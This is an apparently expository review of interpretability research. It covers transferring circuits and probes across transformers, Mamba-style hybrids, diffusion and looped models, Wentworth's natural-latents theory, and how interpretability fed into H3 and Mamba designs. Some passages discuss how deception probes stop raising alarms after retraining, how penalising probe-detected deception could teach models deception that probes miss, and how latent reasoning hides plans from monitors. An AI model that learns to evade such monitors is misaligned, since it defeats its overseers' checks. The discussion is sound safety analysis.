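In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrids a list of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. In Qwen3.5-9B, a block of three recurrent layers builds the query that the next attention layer uses to search the list. When the researchers copied this block's output from a prompt asking about "banana" into one asking about "ginger", the model gave the partner of "banana" in 97 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the format. This is compatible with Afendulev and colleagues' finding that retrieval from the recurrent state alone fails, because they tested what the model carried over from the context, whereas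 this block builds its query while the model reads the question.

Zeng and colleagues then replaced the corresponding block in Granite 4.0, a hybrid that uses Mamba-2, with the one from Qwen. Granite's accuracy recovered to between 92 and 94 per cent without retraining either model. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a resemblance between two circuit diagrams, because the block from one model worked in the other. However, the experiment covered only one artificial task, and a result from two hybrids may not hold in a transformer.

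The circuit also changes with size. Deleting the query-building block reduced accuracy to 13 per cent in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in a small Granite model. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent in the larger Qwen3.5-9B because later attention layers compensated, so deletion tests alone would have missed the block in that model.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a sequence with many masked positions, predicts the missing tokens together, keeps some of its predictions, and repeats this for several rounds.

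Experiments that measure behaviour by the score of the next token do not carry over directly to diffusion models, which have no single next token. If a diffusion model writes 100 tokens over 20 rounds, a researcher could measure or patch it at 2,000 combinations of position and round. A patch in an early round can also change which tokens the model fills in, and these become part of its input in every later round.

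Methods that need only activation vectors are easier to adapt to diffusion models. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of these models with the same objective used for other models. It trains separate dictionaries for masked positions, where the model is making a prediction, and for positions that already contain a token. Patching and circuit analysis first need a new measure of behaviour. Barez and colleagues judge that researchers still lack a mechanistic understanding of diffusion models.

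A diffusion model that can use text on both sides of a position would also be a good test of Sen Sharma and colleagues' idea that reading in order shapes where factual recall happens.

### Latent reasoning and looped models

Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This chain of thought may not reflect everything that influences the answer, but people and automated monitors can read it. It also forces information through a narrow channel, because the model must choose one token at a time from its vocabulary and continue from there.

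Latent reasoning replaces written reasoning with computation that people can't read directly. In its simplest form, the model takes the vector it would have used to choose a token and feeds it back in as the next input. Following the reasoning then requires interpretability tools, where reading the text used to be enough.

Looped models reach a similar result by running the same layers repeatedly. A model that runs six layers four times has the depth of 24 layers with the weights of six. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compares looping with chain of thought by treating a chain of thought as a loop that produces one token per pass. A looped model can develop several thoughts in parallel, and in theory it can imitate a chain of thought.

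Circuit research usually assumes that each component runs at one point in the computation. A looped model runs the same layers several times, and an attention head may compute something different on each pass, so a circuit diagram has to specify the pass as well as the layer. Activation patching can target one pass, but editing a weight matrix, as in a rank-one edit to a stored fact, affects every pass. A probe trained on activations from the first pass might fail on those from the fourth.

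The order of reasoning steps can disappear too. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes a method that refines a fixed set of latent vectors together instead of producing them one after another. A researcher therefore could not assume that the third vector represents the third step.

Some evidence suggests that latent reasoning remains readable. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) probed the structure, content and causal role of latent vectors in models with up to 8 billion parameters. It reports that the vectors represent meaningful steps, and that adjusting them along directions found by the probes improved reasoning without changing the weights. These results show that probing and steering can work on such models, but they are weaker support for safety monitoring, because probes test for things a researcher has already thought of, whereas a written chain of thought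 can reveal a plan that nobody expected.

### New training for the same architecture

Training can also change a model a great deal while its architecture stays fixed. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions and then commonly use reinforcement learning for reasoning. Here the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and weight updates make successful approaches more likely. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* went through reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, safety and agent tasks. Its developers also trained more than ten specialised versions and used them to teach the final model.

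Such training preserves everything a probe relies on, so probing should still work as a method. Whether an existing probe still works depends on how training has changed the activations. A linear probe computes a score w · h + b from an activation vector h. If training shifts that vector by δ, the score changes by w · δ.

Suppose a probe for deception gives deceptive examples an average score of +2 and honest ones −2, and raises an alarm when a score is above zero. If training lowers every score by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. The probe still separates the two groups, but it no longer raises alarms, and a new threshold would fix this. If training lowers only the deceptive scores, the averages become −1 and −2, and a new threshold would help much less. The developers would have to train a new probe, which requires examples of deception by the new model.

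Feature dictionaries can fail less visibly. Developers can run an old sparse autoencoder on the new model and check how accurately it reconstructs the activations. A large rise in error would show that the dictionary no longer fits, but a small rise would be less informative, because a rare new feature adds little to the average error and an old feature may keep its direction but play a different role. Reinforcement learning might create the features that matter most for safety, such as one for exploiting a flaw in the program that checks answers.

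It is unclear how often older interpretability tools still work after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and much of the evidence is indirect. Barez and colleagues report that monitoring methods and steering vectors can work well on familiar inputs but degrade substantially on unfamiliar ones. This training changes the inputs as well as the weights, since much of what the model processes is its own long chains of thought.

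In the Qwen Team's experiments, some conclusions drawn early in training did not hold later. Letting each layer read only two of the four residual branches made almost no difference at first but did harm as training continued. Removing token-position information from the attention layers also seemed harmless at first, but after later training, models without it were much more likely to keep generating text without stopping. These experiments tested design choices rather than probes, but a researcher who studied only the early model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which parts mattered.

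Repairing a probe may take little work. Armstrong and colleagues used a linear map to transfer probes and steering vectors between quite different transformers, and two versions of one model should usually be more alike than those were. NVIDIA has published both the base and the fully trained version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, so researchers could fit probes and dictionaries to the base version and measure how well they work on the fully trained one.

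Training could also make a model harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that capable models may learn to represent information in ways that resist known interpretability tools. If developers penalised a model whenever a probe detected deception, they would reward both honest behaviour and deception that the probe could not detect. If the model learned such deception, the old probe would fail because of the training itself, and a linear map between the model's versions before and after training might not restore it.

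Continued learning after release would make these checks a regular task. At present, developers can test a probe on a fixed version of a model before many people use it. If the weights kept changing during use, every update could shift the activations again, and copies of a model that learned from different users could diverge. If the probe then raised fewer alarms, the model might have improved or the probe might have stopped working. To find out which, developers would need to rerun the probe on a saved set of labelled examples after each update.

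## Theories meant to hold for any architecture

If researchers have to recheck their probes and rebuild their dictionaries after every change of model, interpretability will always lag behind. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, argues for looking from the start for principles that apply to any learning system. *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* (2022) compares interpretability with physics, where working out the laws of mechanics was worth the effort because engineers could reuse them indefinitely. Most knowledge about a neural network, Wentworth says, loses its value when the next network appears, and even more of it becomes obsolete when the architecture changes.

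The experiments on recurrent models suggest that this view was too pessimistic about tools but more accurate about findings, which researchers still have to check in each new model.

### Wentworth's three requirements

Wentworth wants interpretability to meet three requirements:

1. The tools carry over. They keep working when the architecture or training changes, or when a model's concepts shift while it is running, without large new investment each time.
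2. The tools connect structures inside a model to things that people understand. These can be mathematical, such as a search process, or part of the world, such as trees. A set of loosely correlated proxies is not enough.
3. Nothing important bypasses the tools. Detecting search processes gives little assurance if the model can also optimise in some way that the detector misses.

He also warns that understanding each of 100 parts separately is not the same as understanding the system they form. If it were, neural networks would not be mysterious, because single neurons and weights are very simple.

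The third requirement is the most demanding. The discussion of *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* gives a reason for it. If developers keep redesigning a model until their tools find no problems, the final model may still have problems that the tools can't detect. A tool that finds only some problems therefore can't safely guide design in this way.

### Selection theorems

A selection theorem describes the internal structure that a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, the training of a neural network or competition for profit. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth counts several older results as examples, including the coherence theorems, which concern an agent that accepts or refuses bets. Under these theorems, the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility if no other strategy would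 do at least as well in every case and better in some. The theorems' assumptions do not involve attention or recurrence, so they should apply to networks that use either.

A general theorem can fail because of an assumption that nobody noticed. Wentworth gives an example in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview. An ideal stock market as a whole need not maximise any utility function. The coherence theorems seem to imply that it does, since no one can reliably extract money from it, but they assume that preferences do not depend on history, and the market's preferences can. Suppose its traders together start with 100 shares each of Apple and Google and end with 150 of each. They might then swap the shares at one to one or at two to one, depending on whether earlier trades enriched people who prefer Apple or people who prefer Google. A theorem about neural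 networks could contain a similar assumption, and a new architecture might be the first to violate it.

Wentworth would use selection theorems to carry a finding from one network to another:

1. Find a circuit in the first network, such as one that filters its input in a certain way.
2. Work backwards through a theorem to the feature of the environment that caused training to favour this circuit.
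3. Work forwards to the structure that the same feature should produce in the second network.

Wentworth objects to comparing the two networks directly because an exhaustive search for matching structures would take far too much computation, and researchers would not know in advance which change of architecture would make the search fail. A commenter suggested reducing the computation by showing both networks the same images and pairing the units that respond alike. The reply was that individual units may be the wrong things to compare. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba and found that autoencoder features matched well but neurons hardly matched at all, which partly supports both the suggestion and the reply.

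The theorems that step 2 requires did not exist in 2022. Working backwards to the environment also requires a way to describe what is in it, so Wentworth began with a theory of abstraction.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The standard example, which Wentworth repeats in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, an observer who began with even slight uncertainty can predict only what follows from the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to rely on these three quantities, because the limit comes from the gas rather than the observer's mind.

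The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this idea to the world in general. It claims that the world allows short summaries of this kind, that many different learning systems come to use roughly the same ones, and that these include the concepts people use every day. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth distinguishes abstraction, which concerns the structure of the world, from modularity, which concerns the structure of a mind. Because the two are distinct, it is a substantial claim that training will arrange a network's insides to reflect the world's natural divisions.

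If the hypothesis is true, researchers should not simply choose neurons or directions as their units of meaning. Wentworth argues in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) that such choices favour whatever is easy to measure. A neuron with five unrelated meanings may show that the researcher picked the wrong unit, not that the network is hopelessly complicated. A theory of abstraction ought to identify the right units in any network.

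Information theory gives Wentworth some hope that such a theory is possible. Suppose engineers design a device whose stray radio signals have zero correlation with its internal signals. An eavesdropper may still recover secrets from more complicated statistical patterns. If the engineers instead achieve zero mutual information, no analysis of the radio signals can reveal anything about the internal ones. Mutual information matches what people mean by a leak so exactly that an adversary can't exploit a gap in the definition. Wentworth wants equally robust definitions for the concepts inside AI systems.

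### Natural latents

The programme's main mathematical result concerns latent variables, or latents, which are unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain its observations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) call a latent Λ natural over the parts X_1, …, X_n of a system if it meets two conditions.

The first is mediation. Once Λ is known, the parts are independent of one another:

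P(X_1, …, X_n | Λ) = P(X_1 | Λ) × … × P(X_n | Λ)

The second is redundancy. Any single part is enough to determine Λ:

H(Λ | X_i) = 0 for every i

Here H(Λ | X_i) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty in bits that remains about Λ after seeing X_i. In the approximate version, it only has to stay below a small error ε, and the mediation condition is relaxed similarly. Temperature is approximately natural over well-separated regions of a gas, because it can be estimated from any one region and the regions are nearly independent once it is known.

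A biased coin shows how the conditions work. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and someone tosses it 2,000 times. Let X_1 be the first 1,000 tosses and X_2 the rest. An observer who does not know the bias and sees 612 heads in the first half should expect roughly 600 in the second. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the tosses are independent given the bias, so an observer who knows it learns nothing about the second half from the first.

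The coin's bias is an approximate natural latent because it satisfies redundancy only approximately. One half of the flips might give an estimate of 0.612 and the other 0.591, and neither determines the bias to many decimal places. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from each half, but the rounded value no longer accounts for everything the halves have in common.

A cruder variable is whether most of the tosses in the first half were heads. The second half nearly always has the same majority, except when the coin is almost fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that, if every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, seeing the second half leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about this variable, out of a possible 1 bit. But the variable fails mediation because it leaves out how large the majority was. If 90 per cent of the first half were heads, the second half probably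 has a similar share.

### When one model's concepts translate into another's

Two observers can make identical predictions and have completely different models. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. The theorem in *Natural Latents* states when Alice can be certain that Bob's latent contains hers. It has two conditions:

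- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations X_1 and X_2.
- Each observer's latent satisfies mediation, so that X_1 and X_2 are independent once it is known.

Given these conditions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

To prove this, suppose Alice's latent is natural, and hold Bob's at one value. X_1 and X_2 are then independent. But Alice could compute her latent from either X_1 or X_2 alone, so it must be independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore goes with a single value of Alice's.

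The other direction uses the fact that Bob may choose X_1 itself as his latent, since X_1 and X_2 are trivially independent given X_1. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so her latent must be a function of X_1. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X_2, and together these give redundancy.

Small errors do not ruin the result. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation with error ε_med and Alice's satisfies redundancy with error ε_red, then the uncertainty about Alice's latent, once Bob's is known, is at most

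ε_med + 2ε_red

In the coin example, mediation is exact and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so once the bias is known, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain about whether the first half of the flips was mostly heads.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether a concept is likely to survive in future theories, as Newtonian gravity survives within general relativity. The hope for interpretability is that researchers could similarly check whether a concept is likely to survive in unknown future architectures. But many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only when the parts share some quantity with certainty and are otherwise independent.

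### From the theorem to a general tool

The case for building interpretability on this theory has three steps:

1. The environment fixes which concepts are useful, largely regardless of who uses them.
2. Capable systems that learn from that environment converge on those concepts.
3. A tool that looks for those concepts will therefore work on any capable system, whatever its architecture.

The theorem supports parts of the first two steps under idealised conditions. Each step also faces objections that the theorem does not settle.

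### Whether the environment fixes the concepts

Whether a variable is a natural latent depends on how one divides the system into parts. Suppose two particles are always in the same half of a box, but their positions within that half are independent. The half they occupy is a natural latent because either particle reveals it and it accounts for all the correlation between them. If one instead describes the pair by its midpoint and the distance and direction from one particle to the other, the midpoint still reveals the half but the distance and direction do not, so the half is no longer a natural latent.

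Wentworth replies that physics gives a strongly preferred division into regions of space and time, and that no sensible learner would begin by mixing the states of distant places. Critics answer that physicists routinely describe systems by their centre of mass. Wentworth's reply is most convincing for physical objects. The right parts are less clear for a concept such as deception, which a language model learns from text.

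Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who shared the hope behind the programme, reviewed Wentworth's earlier mathematics in 2023 and found that it fell short of the claims made for it. One theorem held only for an infinite number of variables, and Soares pointed out that a theory of the concept "window" must work for a finite number of windows. Another assumed that short summaries of the evidence exist, which was what most needed explaining. Wentworth accepted both points.

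The 2025 theorem answers the first of them, because it works with as few as two parts and bounds the error. The bound worsens as the number of parts grows, so it helps to treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two groups of 500. The theorem does not explain why natural latents should be common. The worked examples are still gases, dice and coins, and no one has proven that windows or trees meet the conditions.

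Some readers doubt that a compact theory is possible. One commenter on the 2025 update compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas.

### Whether capable learners converge on them

Soares also expects that any definition loose enough to include windows will allow a vast number of natural abstractions. The ones a mind uses would then depend on its architecture, training and goals. This objection matters most for transfer, because a future model could use different but equally natural concepts from the ones today's tools detect.

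The theorem shows only that one could compute Alice's concept from Bob's, and Bob might never represent it separately. Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive arguments, which the paper does not prove, that training would still favor convergence. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything the parts share, so storing it should help a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that one can infer from any single part, so tracking it should help a system that can't rely on any single input.

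Measured similarity between networks moderately supports the second step, at least for simple features in models trained on the same text. A critic of the hypothesis argued in 2026 that current systems resemble each other because they all learn from photographs, text and code that people made at a human scale, and because they share many biases in how they learn. Systems trained on other kinds of data, or at other scales, might learn different concepts. Comparing two architectures on the same text cannot distinguish this explanation from Wentworth's.

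Some concepts may also depend on the mind that holds them. Another commenter on the 2025 update gave the examples of love and humour, which could be natural concepts for humans but much less natural for an AI. If human values also depend on the mind that holds them, a tool that finds only shared concepts would miss some of the most important ones.

### Whether one tool could then work on every learner

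Two models may store the same information in different forms. Some mathematical functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one model stored a concept and another stored only the output of such a function applied to it, both would contain the concept in the information-theoretic sense, but no usable probe could read it from the second. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but it may be impossible in practice to find or run.

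Wentworth agreed with this criticism in 2023 and said representation was the main focus of his work. The 2025 update still lists it as an open problem. Experiments have partly answered the question by showing that many concepts correspond to directions in the residual streams of both transformers and recurrent models. But researchers found this by trial and error, and no theorem predicts whether the next architecture will represent concepts this way.

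The third requirement is that nothing important bypass the tool. If natural abstractions summarise everything that matters at a distance, a model gains nothing by using other concepts, so this requirement should be met. The argument is plausible for a model that predicts a gas, but weaker for one that exploits a flaw in the program that checks its answers, because that model may need details of the flaw that matter nowhere else.

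Critics have also complained that the programme has produced few working tools. In 2023, two years after Wentworth announced a plan to test the hypothesis, they said that no major experiment had followed, while ordinary interpretability research was already producing evidence about convergence. Wentworth replied that he had run small checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. He said he was trying to reach the right theory quickly, and that experiments could easily measure the wrong thing until he had worked out the remaining details. That is a fair defence of an early theory, but the third step has still not been demonstrated. None of the techniques carried over so far to Mamba, RWKV or hybrid models came from this work.

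### The programme since 2025

By the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had moved on from natural latents, their focus for most of 2023 and 2024. The 2025 update calls natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far and says the next one is unknown. It divides the remaining work into two parts.

One approach, the theory of natural latents, starts from the world. It indicates which quantities, such as temperature and pressure, should appear in a high-level description, but not the laws that relate them. It also does not explain how to fill in realistic low-level detail from a high-level summary, or why engineers in so many fields draw systems as boxes joined by lines.

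The other approach starts from minds. Researchers would train networks with different architectures on data from the physical world, see which structures recur, and use them to learn about the world's natural abstractions. Comparisons like the one between Pythia and Mamba are small steps in this direction, although those models learned from text. Wentworth considers this the less developed approach.

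The online version of *Natural Latents* originally announced a proof about a looser kind of natural latent, which the parts need not determine exactly. The proof was supposed to show that wherever a latent of this kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell later added that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the question remains open. The theorem about Alice and Bob still stands, but it may cover fewer real systems than Wentworth and Lorell had hoped.

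Few people work on these questions. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, estimates the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers. It also lists related work by others, including condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts.

### Causal abstraction and singular learning theory

Two other theories make few assumptions about architecture. Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. It requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables such that changing an activation has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

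Suppose researchers think that a network adds three numbers by first adding two of them. They run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then replace the activations that should hold 1 + 2 in the first run with those that should hold 4 + 5 in the second. If they are right, the network will compute 9 + 3 and answer 12. This test, a more systematic form of activation patching, works on any system whose internal states researchers can read and replace.

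Causal abstraction is closer to practical use than natural latents, but it only tests proposed explanations, so researchers still have to guess the algorithm. They also have to limit how complex the map is, because a sufficiently flexible map can make a network appear to carry out almost any algorithm. They often allow only linear maps, which brings back an assumption about how networks represent things.

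Singular learning theory is about which solutions a model learns. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule, it scores each region of possible weights by approximately

F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the error of the best weights in the region, and λ measures the effective complexity of the solution there. The learner favours regions with low F. With few examples, a simple and less accurate solution can win. With more, the first term dominates and a complex, accurate solution takes over. The formula applies to transformers and recurrent models alike, although each has its own values of L and λ.

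Wentworth thinks that singular learning theory, or something like it, is probably a necessary foundation for the approach that starts from minds, but he adds that it does not explain how a network represents the structure of its environment. A commenter on the 2025 update doubted that the theory describes real training well, because a Bayesian learner weighs every possible setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent uses information only about the neighbourhood of the current one. The commenter estimated that if a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, finding it would take a number of steps that grows like e^(1000c), for some constant c. If training can assemble the same solution from useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the number grows like e^(50c). What a network learns therefore depends on which intermediate steps are useful, which may differ between architectures.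 Two architectures could then learn different solutions from the same data, even if the same solution would be best for both.

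## How interpretability findings feed into more capable designs

Capabilities spillover is the use of interpretability results to make AI systems more capable. A principle that held for every architecture would help people who design new models as much as those who study them, but findings about a single architecture can help designers too. The best-documented case began with the induction head, the attention head that completes repeated patterns in transformers, and led to the Mamba architecture.

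### Three routes

In 2023 the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether publishing interpretability research could speed up AI capabilities. They described three ways in which it might:

- **Direct insight:** A study reveals something that improves models. For instance, an attempt to make a network easier to interpret might also make it more efficient. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no such case.
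- **Motivation:** A finding gives other researchers an idea for a better model. Two capabilities papers had cited the work on induction heads as a core motivation.
- **Faster iteration:** A tool shows developers whether a model has learned a particular concept, so they can adjust its training and try again sooner.

They noted that most past advances came from high-level ideas and trial and error, not from a detailed understanding of networks. This did not reassure them much, because interpretability may have been too weak to help anyone. Tools good enough to help with safety would probably also help with capabilities. They thought fundamental insights carried the most risk, since these can change architectures or training methods, and that probes and further examples of known circuits carried little.

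### From induction heads to H3

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why state-space models predicted text less well than transformers. They tested both on two artificial tasks inspired by Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears once within a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model receives pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and has to output "2".

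The table gives the accuracy of small two-layer models on these tasks. The last column gives the perplexity (prediction error, so lower is better) of separate models with about 125 million parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens of web text. S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier state-space models, and H3 is the design Fu and colleagues proposed.

| Model | Induction-head task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity |
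|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier models lacked two abilities. They could not reliably remember the token that came after a particular event, and they could not compare tokens from different parts of the text. Attention does both, because it scores every pair of tokens and copies from the best matches. The H3 layer does them with two recurrences and two multiplications:

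output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

As in attention, the layer computes Q, K and V from each token. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. On the sequence "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the layer can work as follows:

1. SSM_shift delays each key by one token, so the key for "a" arrives at the position of "2".
2. Multiplying by V lets "2" into the part of the memory reserved for "a", because the previous token was "a".
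3. SSM_diag holds the result for the rest of the sequence.
4. At the final "a", multiplying by Q releases the stored "2" and blocks the values stored for other keys.

H3 reduced the gap in perplexity between state-space models and the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4. Fu and colleagues' hybrid, which used attention in two of its 12 layers, beat the transformer by 1.0 point. One larger hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size.

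These figures are weaker evidence for the value of the two tasks than H3's success suggests. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but better at predicting text. With two attention layers, it also came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid, presumably because the attention layers could then do the recall. H3 also did not fully replace attention. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a pure H3 model averaged 40.4 without examples in the prompt, compared with 50.8 for a GPT-Neo of the same size and 53.9 for the hybrid.

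### Hyena and Mamba

Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 into Hyena, which alternates multiplications with convolutions that can span the whole text. Poli and colleagues called induction and recall "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks" and made them harder with longer sequences and larger vocabularies. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2 per cent, H3 0.6 per cent and RWKV 2.3 per cent.

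At 355 million parameters, Hyena predicted text about as well as a transformer and needed roughly 20 per cent less computation to train. Poli and colleagues also found that models ranked in the same order on the artificial tasks as on real text, which is better evidence for using such tasks than the H3 results are.

*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, identifies time invariance as a remaining weakness of H3 and Hyena, meaning that their recurrence follows the same fixed rule at every token. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) used two tasks to explain why this matters. A fixed rule can copy tokens across a constant gap, because only timing matters. In the first task, selective copying, the relevant tokens lie at random distances among irrelevant ones, so the model has to use the tokens' content to select which ones to keep. The second, a version of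 the induction-head task, requires the model to recall a token only in the right context.

Mamba addressed this by making the rule depend on the current token. Gu and Dao reported that it solved both tasks, even on sequences of more than a million tokens. On ordinary text, a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

Designers still use the induction-head task. *Geometric SSM* (2025) tests a new state-space design on it and on a harder version, where the trigger is a sequence of tokens instead of a single token. The harder version exposes a limit in Mamba's selection rule, which on its own looks only at the current token.

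### The task crossed over, but the circuit did not

H3's designers mainly took from transformer research a description of a job: remember what followed a token, and retrieve it when the token returns. The attention heads that do this job in a transformer did not carry over. Each architecture does it with different parts:

| Step | Transformer | H3 | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link a token to the one before it | Previous-token head | Shift recurrence | Short convolution |
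| Keep the link for later | Stored keys and values | Diagonal recurrence | State |
| Retrieve the answer | Induction head | Multiplication by Q | Read-out from the state |

In Trott's terms, the match is functional. A functional description helps interpretability researchers by indicating what to look for in an unfamiliar model. It also helps designers, because it specifies what a new layer must be able to do without requiring that the layer use attention.

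The short convolution has a more direct link to interpretability. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a 2026 blog post by the model's developers, traces it through H3 to an experiment by Olsson and colleagues. They changed the transformer so that each head could blend a token's key with the previous token's key, to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning. This change let a single attention layer form an induction head without a separate previous-token head. H3's shift recurrence gives a state-space model a similar ability.

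A modification that researchers made to test a hypothesis thus became a design component. This is closer to a direct insight than to motivation, but designers might have found the modification anyway. The post also credits an early version to RWKV-4 and does not connect that version to interpretability.

### Whether the advance lasted

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3 and Hyena, treated them as proof that spillover was real but considered this type of architecture unlikely to become the state of the art. Chan replied that, to his knowledge, no advance credited to interpretability had contributed to state-of-the-art models or remained useful as models grew. He cited the Bitter Lesson, Richard Sutton's argument that simple methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. Chan added that because so few advances last,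 each case is weak evidence about the next, and a single lasting one could matter a great deal.

The hybrid models of 2025 and 2026 are evidence against the reply, since several large ones, including Nemotron 3, use far more recurrent layers than attention layers. According to *Mamba-3 Part 1*, the short convolution is now a core part of most strong recurrent designs. The leading closed models may or may not use such layers, but this line of work has clearly carried over to larger models.

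Chan had changed his mind before most of these models appeared. In March 2024, after reading the Mamba paper, he called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete effects on capabilities. He thought it substantially weakened the earlier claim that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models.

He still gave interpretability only a small share of the credit, because researchers had long studied models on toy tasks. Fu and colleagues trace associative recall to a 2016 paper, and Gu and Dao trace one version of the copying task to the same year, well before anyone described induction heads. A commenter on another forum post, *a rocket interpretability analogy*, similarly argued that no one had yet used interpretability to make a major advance that would not have happened without it.

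Two results support this more sceptical view. The designs that lasted are hybrids, and in a hybrid, H3 beat a layer that had failed the toy tasks by only 0.2 points of perplexity. Mamba-3 drops the short convolution, because its new recurrence and a few added constants seem to replace it. Putting the convolution back made performance slightly worse. Small models without it were harder to train on artificial recall tasks, but retrieval from realistic text was no worse. The toy tasks may therefore be a less reliable guide to design than they were in 2022.

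Chan's original claim about what had lasted no longer holds. But it is still plausible that researchers would have built similar models at about the same time without the work on induction heads.

### Attention sinks

Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability has led to many improvements. Besides H3, the examples include a 2013 image classifier that researchers improved by visualising what its layers responded to, and better ways of recording token positions in transformers. Potts also credits the study of attention sinks with several fundamental improvements.

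An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of a head's attention although its content hardly matters. Sinks arise because a head's attention weights must sum to one. If the score for token j is s_j, its weight is

exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

where the sum covers all the tokens the head can read. A head that finds nothing relevant must still put its weight somewhere, and the first token is always available.

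This explained a failure in long conversations. To save memory, developers had tried keeping only the keys and values of the most recent tokens, but predictions collapsed once the first token was dropped. Suppose the first token contributes 90 to the softmax denominator and all the others together contribute 10. The others then receive a tenth of the attention. Without the first token, they receive all of it, and a head that was almost inactive adds ten times as much of their values to the residual stream.

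In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that a model can continue writing fluently with a fixed amount of memory if it keeps the keys and values of the first few tokens along with the recent ones. It still can't use the text it has dropped.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models build a related idea into the architecture. Each head learns a number b, and the weight becomes

exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(s_k))

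The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one, so a head can give all of them almost no weight without using a sink. This is a better example than H3 of an insight that directly improved large models.

Whether this research counts as interpretability depends on the definition. Potts accepts that much of it was informal analysis, unlike the structured methods that dominate the field, but counts it anyway. Spillover into more capable designs is common under this broad definition, but if only work on features and circuits counts, H3 and its successors remain the main example.

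### Whether safety would benefit first

In 2019 Chris Olah, later a co-author of the paper on induction heads, expected interpretability to bring significant returns before it sped up capabilities. Developers could already improve models effectively with standard deep learning methods and automated searches through many possible designs. Olah thought design based on understanding would have to improve a great deal to compete.

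The best example Olah could give of interpretability improving capabilities was a study of checkerboard patterns in the images that generators produced. These networks enlarged an image by adding overlapping patches. When the width of a patch was not a multiple of the spacing between patches, some pixels received more contributions than others, which created the pattern. Enlarging the image first and then applying an ordinary convolution avoided this. Olah pointed out that the change helped the networks do what their designers intended more than it raised benchmark scores.

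The order of events since then does not clearly favour Olah's view. H3 appeared in the same year as the induction heads paper, but in 2025 Potts, who is optimistic about the field, wrote that interpretability still had no clear success story in safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, no analysis of circuits or activations played a part.

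Olah's reasoning about competition has held up better than the forecast. Researchers still design models mostly by trial and error, and even the H3 line needed new algorithms to make its layers run fast on existing chips.

### Using interpretability during training

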